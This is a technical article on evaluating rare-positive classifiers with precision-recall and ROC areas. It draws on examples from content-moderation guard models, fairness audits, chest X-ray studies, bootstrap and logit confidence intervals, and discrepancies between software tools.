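| Safe or unsafe | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Criminal planning | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| Self-harm | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
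| Mean of six categories | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The three systems rank in the same order in the first and last rows, but the binary area doesn't show how badly the two services do on some categories. Nearly half the prompts are unsafe, so even a random ranking would have a binary area of about 0.48. Criminal planning accounts for 58% of the unsafe prompts and self-harm for 1.3%, so a system could miss every self-harm prompt with little effect on its binary area.

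OpenAI's score of 0.035 for weapons is close to the chance level of about 0.02, mostly because of a mismatch of policies: neither service had a category for weapons. The test was also easier for the services than for Llama Guard, because Inan and colleagues removed prompts with other kinds of harm from the services' category tests but counted them as negatives for Llama Guard. They acknowledge that leaving out these difficult negatives can inflate results.

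### Moderation under another policy

Binary areas can also hide problems when a guard model is tested on a dataset with different rules. On OpenAI's own moderation dataset, Llama Guard had a binary area of 0.847, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's service. Llama Guard reached 0.872, above OpenAI's service, when its instructions included a few examples of each category.

Llama Guard's precision-recall areas for individual categories on this dataset were lower than its binary area. Its original policy grouped harms differently from OpenAI's, for instance by combining violence and hate, which OpenAI's separated. When policies differ like this, a model may detect that a text is harmful without identifying which rule it breaks. That may be enough for a system that blocks every harmful text, but not for one that sends threats and self-harm to different teams.

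Llama Guard's area on a third dataset, ToxicChat, was 0.626, the highest of the three systems. This is much lower than 0.945, but the datasets define harm differently and may differ in prevalence, so the drop alone doesn't measure how much worse the ranking became.

Foo and Khoo (2024) built LionGuard, a guard model for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Their 138,000 texts included 8,375 unsafe ones, of which 7,295 were toxic (rude or profane). Only 82, or 0.06% of all texts, encouraged self-harm. *LionGuard* reports a precision-recall area for the binary safe/unsafe label and one for each of seven categories, but no micro or macro average over the categories.

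LionGuard's binary area is 0.819, almost the same as its 0.827 for toxic texts. The other six categories range from 0.413 to 0.514, and the mean of all seven is 0.53. The binary area therefore indicates fairly well how the model does on toxic language, but it is a poor guide to the other categories. LionGuard leads OpenAI's service by 0.819 to 0.675 on the binary area, but only by 0.507 to 0.488 on self-harm. The test set probably contains about a dozen self-harm texts, too few to show whether such a small difference is real.

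The order of systems changes for some categories. OpenAI's service has a higher binary area than Perspective (0.675 against 0.588) but a lower area on harassment (0.081 against 0.126). A macro average over all seven categories is not available for every system, because some systems lack a matching category. Only two categories, hateful and violent texts, have results for all four systems. Averaging those two areas ranks the systems in the same order as the binary area, with LionGuard highest, followed by OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard.

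Several newer papers do not use area under a curve for their main comparisons. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports recall, false positive rate and F1 rather than AUPRC, because many commercial services return only a decision, not a score. *ProGuard* (2025) measures how accurately models identify kinds of harm under its own policy and others, and uses F1 to measure how well they detect risks that fit none of the listed categories.

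*LionGuard 2* (2025) gives F1 for each category on several datasets, after matching their categories to its own. For the more serious of two self-harm levels, Azure AI Content Safety has an F1 of 65.7% on a Singaporean dataset, 59.3% on SimpleSafetyTests and 29.8% on BeaverTails. An overall average would hide this variation. The threshold, the prevalence, the definition of self-harm and the quality of the ranking could all have contributed to it, and F1 alone cannot separate their effects.

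In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) test the effect of a policy change alone. They collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women and sorted them into four levels of risk. They then revised the rules, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not the posts themselves. Their system, CaseLaw, compares each post with labelled precedents and takes a vote. After the revision, they updated the precedents' labels without retraining the model.

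CaseLaw's macro precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. All six methods kept the same order on both macro precision and macro recall. Lu and colleagues also give precision and recall for each risk level, which shows where each method got worse. But they don't report precision-recall area, so readers can't tell whether a new threshold would have recovered some of the fine-tuned model's losses.

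## What changes when the average runs over groups?

Each example belongs to only one group, such as a hospital or a language, and groups often differ in size and prevalence. A model can therefore raise pooled AP just by recognising which group an example comes from. Macro AP over groups removes this shortcut, but it can hide false alarms from one group and poor results in the worst group.

### Two averages with different baselines

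Suppose a screening model covers one group of 1,000 people with 1% prevalence and another of 100 people with 20% prevalence.

| | People | Positives | Chance AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Both groups pooled | 1,100 | 30 | 2.7% |
| Mean of the two groups | | | 10.5% |

The table uses prevalence as the chance level, but for lists this short the exact expected AP of a random ranking is somewhat higher, at 0.033 for the pool (micro) and 0.125 for the mean (macro). An AP of 0.15 is therefore far above chance as a micro AP but only slightly above it as a macro AP.

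A change in the mix of groups also affects the baselines differently. If the smaller group doubled in size and both prevalences stayed the same, the pooled baseline would rise to 4.2%, while the group mean would still be 10.5%.

A model might use only group membership, giving everyone in the smaller group the same high score and everyone in the larger group the same low one. Its AP within each group is at chance, so its macro AP is 0.105. In the pool, precision is 0.20 at the high score, which covers 20 positives, and 0.027 at the low score, which adds the other 10. The micro AP is therefore 0.142, about five times the pooled prevalence.

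Pooled AUROC has the same weakness. It is 0.80 for this model, although AUROC within each group is 0.5.

### Predicting disease from the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in real chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.861.

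A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. The pooled figure was higher than all three single-source figures, so it would have misled a hospital that wanted to know how well the network would rank its own patients.

The network could easily have learned to use the source hospital as a cue, since a second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. To test whether this mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The pooled result was better when prevalence differed roughly tenfold than when it was equal, but the result at Indiana did not improve.

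Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula for the AUROC of a model that uses only each example's source. This AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive comes from the source with the higher prevalence, plus half the share in which the prevalences are equal. For five collections of speech recordings, with prevalences from 11% to 52%, it is 0.697. The same counts give an AP of 0.41, compared with a pooled prevalence of 0.25.

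Polak and colleagues tested six speech models. Five had a pooled AUROC below 0.697, and the sixth reached 0.725. When they held out a whole collection for testing, every model's average AUROC was below 0.5. They then removed speakers until prevalence was about equal in every collection. For one model, this reduced the gap between the pooled and held-out results from 0.206 to 0.023, while removing a similar number of speakers without changing the prevalences left the gap almost unchanged. This is good evidence that differences in prevalence inflated the pooled score, although the collections also differed in language and recording conditions.

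A score can look useful on pooled data even when it does no better than chance within each group. In a synthetic example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), a variable has an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole map but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves.

### When using the group is correct

Group membership can still be legitimate evidence. Suppose a finding on an X-ray is 20 times as common among positives as among negatives. For someone in the 1% group, the finding raises the odds of disease from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a 17% chance. Someone in the 20% group whose X-ray is uninformative still has a 20% chance. A perfectly calibrated model therefore ranks the second person higher.

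Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse this case, in which positives have the same feature distribution in every group, as do negatives, and only prevalence differs. A model that ignores the group has equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups, but the same score corresponds to a different probability of being positive in each group. The best model that uses the group is calibrated in every group, but its recall and false positive rate generally differ between groups. Unequal results therefore do not by themselves show that a model is faulty.

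The best versions of these two models rank people identically within each group, so they have the same macro AP. Only their pooled AP differs, and it is higher for the model that uses the group. Favoring that model makes sense if one queue serves everyone and the prevalences are stable. But if each group's prevalence changes separately, the kind of shift that *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies, the model may put people from different groups in the wrong order.

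### Whose mistakes count for more

McDermott and colleagues argue that pooled AUPRC also gives developers a reason to improve a model mainly for the group with the higher prevalence. AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the list, and a group with few positives tends to have lower scores, so fewer of its mistakes fall there.

Take ten people from two groups, H and L, in order of score:

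H−, H+, H+, H−, L−, L−, L−, L+, L−, L−

Half of group H is positive, compared with a sixth of group L. Each group has one negative ranked directly above a positive, at ranks 1 and 2 for H and 7 and 8 for L. Swapping either pair raises pooled AUROC by 0.048. Pooled AP rises by 0.167 for the swap in H but by only 0.018 for the swap in L, so a developer who could fix only one mistake would fix the one in H.

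Their Theorem 3 covers two groups and assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated in one of them. As that group's prevalence goes to zero, the probability approaches 1 that the single correction which most improves pooled AUPRC swaps two members of the other group.

Calibration limits how many members of a rare-positive group can have high scores. The share of the group scoring above t is at most the group's prevalence of positives divided by t. At a prevalence of 1%, for example, no more than 2% of the group can score above 0.5. The group's mistakes therefore tend to rank low in the pooled list, where AUPRC gives them little weight.

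The theorem is weaker support for avoiding AUPRC than it seems. In a test set of fixed size, a group with prevalence close to zero will usually have no positives, and its negatives will score below nearly everyone in the other group. Almost all the remaining mistakes are then in the other group, so the same conclusion holds for AUROC. The two metrics differ when the lower-prevalence group still has some positives, as in the ten-person example, but the theorem doesn't cover how large the difference is.

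### Testing the effect

McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. They repeatedly changed the scores to improve either pooled AUROC or pooled AUPRC in each of 20 randomly sampled datasets.

In the first procedure, each of 50 steps corrected the one mistake that would most improve the chosen metric. Choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, while choosing by AUROC helped both groups about equally. The second procedure was closer to ordinary model selection, since a change could also make the ranking worse. Each of 25 steps made about 15 attempts at randomly moving scores by up to three places, and kept the best one. In this procedure, choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC raised it for both groups.

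However, the second procedure simulated only 100 people per group, so the 1% group had about one positive, and its AUROC in each dataset depended on where that person ranked. Averaging over 20 datasets reduces the noise, but the experiment shows only that the effect can occur.

They also tested the idea on four public datasets, each divided by sex and by race:

| Outcome (dataset) | Divided by | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence | Ratio |
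|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (adult) | Sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.81 |
| Income above $50,000 (adult) | Race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.02 |
| Death in intensive care (mimic) | Race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.49 |
| Reoffending within two years (compas) | Sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.32 |
| Reoffending within two years (compas) | Race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.31 |
| Passing the bar exam (lsac) | Race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.25 |
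| Death in intensive care (mimic) | Sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.05 |
| Passing the bar exam (lsac) | Sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.01 |

For each row, they trained many models that weighted the two groups differently. They then checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to favour the higher-prevalence group, and whether this tendency was stronger than among models with a high overall AUROC. They measured favouring by the difference between the groups' AUROCs.

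The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where the prevalences differed more, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did. Across the eight rows, this effect grew with the difference in prevalence, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.905 (1 means the two rankings match exactly).

The correlation is strikingly high, but it comes from eight points in four datasets, so the points aren't independent. The lowest prevalence in the table is 9.3%, and in the bar exam data the positives are the large majority, so the test doesn't include truly rare positives. McDermott and colleagues note that the ratios are well below the ratio of 5 in their simulation, which may explain why the effects were mild. They also acknowledge that perfect calibration is a restrictive assumption, that their theory doesn't allow for a task being harder in one group, and that it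 compares only two groups at a time.

The mechanism is clear, but its effect may not be large in every dataset. Pooled AUROC is not a neutral alternative, as the hospital example shows, because it and the pooled precision-recall area both depend partly on how a model ranks members of different groups against each other.

### Errors between groups

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, measure these errors separately. Their cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, is the chance that a random positive from one group scores above a random negative from another. Pooled AUROC is an average of the AUROCs within groups and the xAUCs between them, each weighted by its share of the positive-negative pairs.

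They trained a model on the COMPAS reoffending data, with people who did not reoffend within two years as positives and people who reoffended violently as negatives:

| Positives from | Negatives from | AUROC or xAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | Black defendants | 0.737 |
| White defendants | White defendants | 0.701 |
| Black defendants | White defendants | 0.604 |
| White defendants | Black defendants | 0.813 |

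Within groups, the model looks slightly better for Black defendants. But a Black defendant who didn't reoffend had a 60% chance of ranking above a white defendant who reoffended violently, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. A second method, designed to improve ranking directly, gave nearly the same figures. Macro averages would not show this gap because they include no comparisons between people from different groups.

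Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, apply a similar idea to toxic comments that mention a particular identity, such as a religion. For each identity they report three AUROCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the identity.
- BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC compares toxic comments that don't mention it with harmless ones that do. A low value points to false alarms about the identity.
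- BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUC compares harmless comments that don't mention it with toxic ones that do. A low value points to missed toxic comments.

Suppose a toxic comment that mentions an identity scores 0.95, and nine harmless ones that mention it score 0.80. Among comments that don't mention it, a toxic one scores 0.70 and a harmless one 0.10. The ranking within each group is perfect, so macro AP is 1. But any shared threshold low enough to catch the second toxic comment also flags all nine harmless ones that mention the identity. Micro AP falls to 0.59, which indicates a problem, and a BPSN AUC of 0 traces the false alarms to those nine comments.

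A smaller shift can leave all three AUROCs at 1. Borkan and colleagues therefore also measure whether positives in one group tend to score higher than positives elsewhere, and likewise for negatives. These comparisons could warn a team, before any false alarms appear, that its shared threshold has little room for error.

### Is macro AP over groups a cure?

Macro AP prevents a large group from dominating the result and does not reward a classifier for recognising groups. It also reduces the imbalance in the ten-person example, where the swap in group H raised pooled AP about nine times as much as the swap in L but raises macro AP only three times as much (0.125 versus 0.042).

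Macro averaging leaves some imbalance between groups because each group's AP still depends on its prevalence. A group with higher prevalence can contribute much more to macro AP, even if the detector separates positives from negatives equally well in every group.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, measures fairness by the difference in AUPRC between demographic groups and aims to make it small. If the groups differ in prevalence, a model that performs equally well on them will usually show a difference in AUPRC, and one that performs worse on the higher-prevalence group could show none. Prevalence-standardised AP is better for both comparing groups and averaging over them.

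*BenchX* (2026), a cancer detection benchmark, also notes that its age, sex and race groups differ in tumour prevalence. It proposes a "balanced" AUROC that gives positives and negatives equal total weight. But ordinary AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so this reweighting doesn't change it.

Even when groups have equal prevalences, a mean can hide poor performance on one of them. Four groups with APs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same macro AP as four groups that all score 0.75. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech benchmark, uses a power mean as a compromise between the mean and the minimum. The power mean raises each group's score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. A power of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and a strongly negative power gives a value close to the minimum. For AUROCs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.80 and a power of −5 gives 0.71.

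When demographic groups span several hospitals, the result also depends on the order of averaging. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this for coverage, how often a model's set of possible answers includes the true one. If coverage for a group is 5 points too high at one hospital and 5 points too low at another, the errors cancel in an average over equally weighted hospitals. Measuring the worst group within each hospital first prevents this cancellation, and the two approaches can rank methods differently.

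### Looking at the worst group

The most direct way to find a group on which a classifier performs poorly is to report the lowest group result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in *Change is Hard* for subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups differ between training and test data. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records.

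Their main measure is worst-group accuracy. A group often combines an attribute with a true label, such as women who have a disease, so accuracy within the group is recall for that label. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy when the training data contained misleading correlations or unequal classes. They helped little when some attributes were rare, and not at all when an attribute was missing from training.

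On the representative datasets that Yang and colleagues plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Changing the threshold alone can produce this trade-off. Suppose a detector finds half the positives and wrongly flags 2% of the negatives, at a prevalence of 1%. If lowering the threshold raises recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 20%, the lower of the two classes' accuracies rises from 50% to 80%, but precision falls from 20% to 4%. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee useful alerts.

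They also compared ways of choosing when to stop training when the groups are unlabelled. Averaged over six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best possible choice. The gap was 8.4 points when stopping at the highest overall AUROC, and only 1.8 points when stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy. Overall AUROC was thus a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, though part of the gap may come from the threshold rather than the ranking. The comparison did not include AUPRC.

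Several newer papers report both an average and a measure of the worst result. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports mean and worst-group accuracy. *FairReL* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfake faces, reports the mean AUROC over six combinations of gender and race, along with the gap between the best and worst combinations, because large groups dominate the overall AUROC.

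The minimum has its own bias, because it falls as the number of groups grows, even if the model is equally good for all of them. If true accuracy is 80% everywhere and each group has 50 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 74% with four groups and 66% with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) raises this problem and suggests averaging the few worst groups instead. Because of this bias, worst-group results are comparable only between models tested on the same groups.

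Worst-group results also depend on how the groups are defined and whether they share a threshold. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), the same training methods raised worst-group accuracy with some ways of dividing the data and lowered it with others. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), blond men were the baseline's worst group on a set of celebrity photographs when all groups shared a threshold. With separate thresholds, no group was consistently worst across the paper's evaluations.

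Sometimes the same group scores lowest across many models. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tests AI agents that build medical prediction models. In its four tasks on deaths in intensive care, the oldest third of patients had the lowest score of any age group in every valid experiment. A result that recurs across so many models is much less likely to be due to sampling chance than a low score for one group in one test.

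With rare positives, even a large group may contain too few cases for a reliable result. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of eye images, leaves out demographic groups with fewer than 10 images, but at 1% prevalence, a group needs about 1,000 images to include 10 positives. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical models, notes that the sample size that matters for differences in recall is the number of positives in the smaller group. The same caution applies to AP because it is also an average over positives.

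## How far can an AP from a few positives be trusted?

An AP computed from a handful of positives can easily be off by 0.2 or more, however many negatives the test set contains. Macro AP is especially vulnerable to this error because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The result also depends on the software, since common tools differ in how they compute the area and how they handle classes with no positives.

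### One positive among ten classes

If a class's only positive ranks first, its AP is 1.0. If one negative then moves above it, the AP falls to 0.5, and macro AP over ten classes falls by 0.05. That drop is about four times a typical new method's gain on LVIS when Dave and colleagues studied it. If the ten classes have 1,000 positives in total, the same positive supplies only one of the 1,000 terms in micro AP, so micro AP barely changes.

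A simple formula shows how quickly the noise shrinks as positives accumulate. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, treat the area as if it were a proportion observed on n positives, which gives the 95% interval

AP ± 1.96 × √(AP × (1 − AP) / n)

The formula for the 95% binomial interval uses the AP and the number of positives, but not the number of negatives. With an AP of 0.60 and 20 positives, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.81. For an AP of 0.50, a margin of 0.05 on either side requires about 384 positives, or about 38,400 examples at 1% prevalence.

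The formula can produce limits outside the possible range of 0 to 1. For an AP of 0.80 from five positives, it gives 0.45 to 1.15. Boyd and colleagues' alternative, the logit interval, converts AP to log odds, ln(AP / (1 − AP)), adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n × AP × (1 − AP)), and converts the two limits back to AP. For the same example, it gives 0.31 to 0.97. The pneumothorax label in Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest test set had about five positives, so an AP for it could hardly have distinguished a mediocre detector from an excellent one.

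The same formula gives a rough idea of the error in an average. Suppose nine classes have 500 positives each, a tenth has five, every AP is 0.70 and so is micro AP. If errors in different classes are independent, the standard errors are:

| | Positives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each common class | 500 | 0.020 |
| The rare class | 5 | 0.205 |
| Macro AP | 4,505 | 0.021 |
| Micro AP | 4,505 | 0.007 |

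The rare class accounts for 92% of the variance of macro AP. Doubling the positives in all nine common classes would leave the standard error of macro AP at 0.021, while finding 45 more positives for the rare class would cut it to 0.009. Micro AP varies less only because the rare class makes up 0.1% of the pooled positives, so its small standard error is no evidence that the detector works on that class.

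### Intervals from resampling

Many researchers use a bootstrap instead of a formula. They sample the test set with replacement to make a new one of the same size, recompute AP, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. They then report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Boyd and colleagues recommend sampling positives and negatives separately, so that every resample has the original prevalence.

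For macro AP, this means keeping the number of positives in each class fixed. Otherwise, a class with one positive disappears from about 37% of resamples, and a class with three disappears from about 5%. When examples carry several labels, resampling separately within each combination of labels keeps all the counts fixed, although an example with a unique combination then appears exactly once in every resample.

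Boyd and colleagues tested four kinds of interval on simulated data with a known true area and a prevalence of 10%. A valid 95% interval should contain the true area in at least 95% of datasets. The formula and logit intervals met this standard. The bootstrap intervals generally fell short, though they came closer with more data. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation did worse. In some settings they contained the true area in fewer than 75% of datasets, and some still fell short with 10,000 examples.

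Boyd and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to bias. Estimates of the area tend to be further from the true value in small samples, and both methods use fewer distinct examples than the original sample contains. Each cross-validation fold has a tenth of them, and a bootstrap resample has about two-thirds. The bootstrap intervals were also sometimes too narrow.

If a class has one positive and it ranks first, every stratified resample has that positive in first place, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. The simple formula also gives an interval of zero width, and the logit interval is undefined. The same happens with five positives that all outrank every negative. A binomial calculation for recall reflects the uncertainty better. If a detector finds five out of five positives at a threshold fixed in advance, its true recall could still be as low as 55% (a one-sided 95% limit).

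The formula and logit intervals therefore seem better for a single class's AP when positives are few, as long as the AP isn't close to 1. But they don't account for a shortage of negatives, and Boyd and colleagues did not test their coverage at prevalences far below 10%. The statistics program MedCalc uses the logit interval, according to its maker's *Precision–Recall Curves*. The bootstrap is still useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as macro AP or the difference between two models, provided each class has a reasonable number of positives.

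Assuming a shape for the score distributions is another way to get more from a small sample. Boyd and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the scores and found that the estimated area converged to the wrong value when the real distributions weren't normal. In *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016) found a less restrictive version accurate even for non-normal scores and at least comparable to the alternatives in small samples.

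### Related examples and paired comparisons

These formulas assume the examples are independent. Suppose 100 positive images come from ten patients, ten from each. If the detector misses one image of a tumour, it will probably miss others of the same tumour. A standard approximation from survey sampling divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 images carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

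The remedy is to resample whole patients, each with all their images. The same applies to frames from one video, messages from one conversation or near-copies of one document. For micro AP over several labels, each image is drawn with all its labels, because the entries it adds to the pooled list are not independent.

What to resample also depends on the claim. Resampling patients at one hospital shows how much AP might vary among other patients there, but not how much it varies between hospitals, which matters more in OOD evaluation. A study with three hospitals has only three independent observations of that variation, so listing the three results is more informative than an interval. These intervals also leave out the variation from retraining the model.

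To compare two methods, an evaluator should apply both to the same resampled examples, record the difference in AP each time, and form an interval for that difference. The same examples tend to be hard for both methods, so much of the noise cancels. If each AP has a standard error of 0.05 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.032, compared with 0.071 if the two were treated as independent. A lead of 0.07 would then be distinguishable from zero in the paired analysis but not in the unpaired one, even though the two methods' separate intervals overlap. MedCalc offers a bootstrap interval for the difference between two precision-recall areas and treats the difference as significant if the interval excludes zero.

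Discarding positives to lower prevalence widens all of these intervals. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, this widened one interval by a factor of 2.46.

### Is AUPRC noisier than AUROC?

Comparing the widths of the AUROC and AUPRC intervals does not show how far AUPRC can be trusted, because the two metrics respond differently to the same improvement. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, based on 69,973 records, 9% of them positive. The 95% interval was 0.639 to 0.654 for AUROC and 0.160 to 0.173 for AUPRC, so AUPRC looks slightly more precise.

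However, AUPRC also rises more slowly than AUROC when a weak model like this one improves. Beam added small amounts to the scores of all the positives, recorded how much both areas rose, and used this to convert the AUPRC interval into AUROC units. The converted interval ran from 0.634 to 0.659, over 70% wider than the AUROC interval. Beam defines resolving power as the reciprocal of this converted width, so a metric with high resolving power can distinguish models of similar quality.

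Beam also simulated 10,000 examples at prevalences from 1% to 50%, with normally distributed scores. AUPRC's converted interval was typically about 10% wider than AUROC's, and about 30% wider for a weak model (AUROC 0.65) at 1% prevalence. It was narrower only for excellent models (AUROC 0.95) at prevalences of 20% or less. Simulations with 1,000 and 100,000 examples gave a similar pattern. AUROC is also imprecise when positives are rare. Its interval for the weak model at 1% prevalence was 0.596 to 0.702, since only 100 of the 10,000 examples were positive.

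Beam then tested whether greater resolving power leads to better choices. Each of 500 trials used 5% of the hospital records to choose among six versions of a model and 80% to test the choice. One trial was excluded. In 218 of the remaining 499, selecting by AUROC and selecting by AUPRC led to different versions. In those 218, the version selected by AUROC had the higher test AUROC 67% of the time and the higher test AUPRC 61% of the time. The average gains were small, at 0.0037 in AUROC and 0.0017 in AUPRC, but they suggest that someone who cares about AUPRC may sometimes do better to select by AUROC and report AUPRC afterwards.

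This evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of model, which was weak. The simulations also improve every positive's score by the same amount, so one model's ROC curve always lies above the other's, and the true values of the two areas never disagree about which model is better. When the curves cross, as they did for Davis and Goadrich's two rankings, AUROC's lower noise doesn't help someone who needs the model that is better at the top of the list.

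### How to join the points

A finite test set gives only scattered points of the precision-recall curve, and the area depends on how software joins them. In the six-example table from the first section, precision is 1.00 when recall first reaches 0.50. It then drops to 0.25 as three negatives pass, and is 0.40 when recall reaches 1.00. Three ways of joining these points give three areas:

- The step sum, which is AP, gives 0.70, as before.
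- A straight line from the lowest precision at recall 0.50 to the point at recall 1.00 gives 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.40)/2 = 0.66.
- A straight line from the highest precision at recall 0.50 gives 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × (1.00 + 0.40)/2 = 0.85.

Boyd and colleagues call the last two the lower and upper trapezoid. Of the eight estimators they compared, they recommend AP, the lower trapezoid, and one that uses the median precision at each recall. The upper trapezoid overestimates the area. With ten positives, no estimator was clearly best, and most gave areas that were too high.

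The choice matters much more when scores are tied. Suppose a detector outputs only yes or no. It flags 10 of 1,000 examples, and five of those ten are positive. Another five positives are among the 990 it doesn't flag. The precision-recall curve then has only two points, a precision of 0.50 at recall 0.50 and a precision of 0.01 at recall 1.00.

| Treatment of ties | Area |
|---|---|
| Step sum | 0.26 |
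| Expected precision if tied examples came in random order | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall | 0.50 |
| AP with tied examples in file order | 0.18 to 0.81 |

The straight lines double the area by including precision the detector never achieves. At 1% prevalence, a detector that gives every example the same score would get 0.505 by this method, even though it can't distinguish positives from negatives. In the last row, the result depends on whether the file lists positives before or after negatives.

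### Ten tools, six answers

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten tools, in the versions current in August 2023, and found all four treatments of ties among them. They estimate that more than 3,000 published studies had used these tools. MLeval and some functions in yardstick and scikit-learn joined tied points with straight lines, while PerfMeas took tied examples in file order. Some tools also started every curve at a precision of 1, left out part of the recall range or omitted points.

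In the first test, the classifier had to identify one type of immune cell among 836,148 cells. It labelled one cluster of cells as that type and all other cells as not, so almost every score was tied. The ten tools gave six different values for the precision-recall area, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of them gave the same AUROC.

These differences also changed rankings. Chen and colleagues recomputed the results of a challenge in which 13 teams predicted a complication of pregnancy. The tools and their options produced 14 rankings, and one team came first in three, tenth in four and last in seven. The areas from PerfMeas and MLeval correlated at −0.76, so teams that did well by one tended to do badly by the other. In another challenge, with 29 methods for predicting which genes a protein regulates, one method came second by PerfMeas and twenty-fifth by MLeval.

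In the 29-method challenge, tools using the step sum or expected precision gave similar results, and the large differences came from straight-line interpolation. Chen and colleagues therefore advise avoiding it and naming the tool, its version and its method. They also recommend reporting, where possible, results from two tools that use different sound methods.

scikit-learn has used the step sum for AP since version 0.19, and scikit-learn's current documentation warns that straight lines can be too optimistic. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) adds support for more array formats to the AP function, but the documented formula is the same. The older problem is still easy to reproduce, however. scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* also contains a general function, `auc`, that joins any points with straight lines. A user who passes it a precision-recall curve gets 0.66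 in the six-example case and 0.50 in the yes-or-no case, where the AP function gives 0.70 and 0.26. A paper that reports "AUPRC computed with scikit-learn" could mean either.

### Classes with no positives

Libraries handle classes with no positives, for which AP is undefined, in different ways:

- scikit-learn's code for version 1.8 issues a warning and sets recall to 1 at every threshold. The AP then comes out as 0. Passing the same curve to `auc` gives 0.5, and the library's AUROC function returns "not a number".
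- TorchMetrics, a library of metrics for PyTorch, returns "not a number" for such a class in an example from its version 1.2.1 documentation.
- PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.MultilabelPrecisionRecallCurve* documents the same convention for recall as scikit-learn.

Suppose nine classes each have an AP of 0.70 and a tenth has no positives. Dropping the empty class gives a macro AP of 0.70, scoring it as 0 gives 0.63, and scoring it as 0.5 gives 0.68. Support-weighted AP is 0.70 in all three cases because the empty class has no weight.

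Counting the AP of a class with no positives as 0 can cause a drop that looks like an effect of distribution shift. If a new hospital's smaller test set has no examples of two findings out of ten, this lowers macro AP from 0.70 to 0.56, even if the model does equally well on the other eight. Dropping the two findings is better, but the comparison is fair only if evaluators recompute the old average over the same eight. They also need to count the false alarms for the two dropped findings separately.

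### Two meanings of "macro"

The area under an averaged precision-recall curve equals macro AP if the curve plots the mean precision of all classes at each level of recall, provided the same interpolation applies throughout. The area can differ from macro AP if the curve instead plots mean precision against mean recall at each shared threshold.

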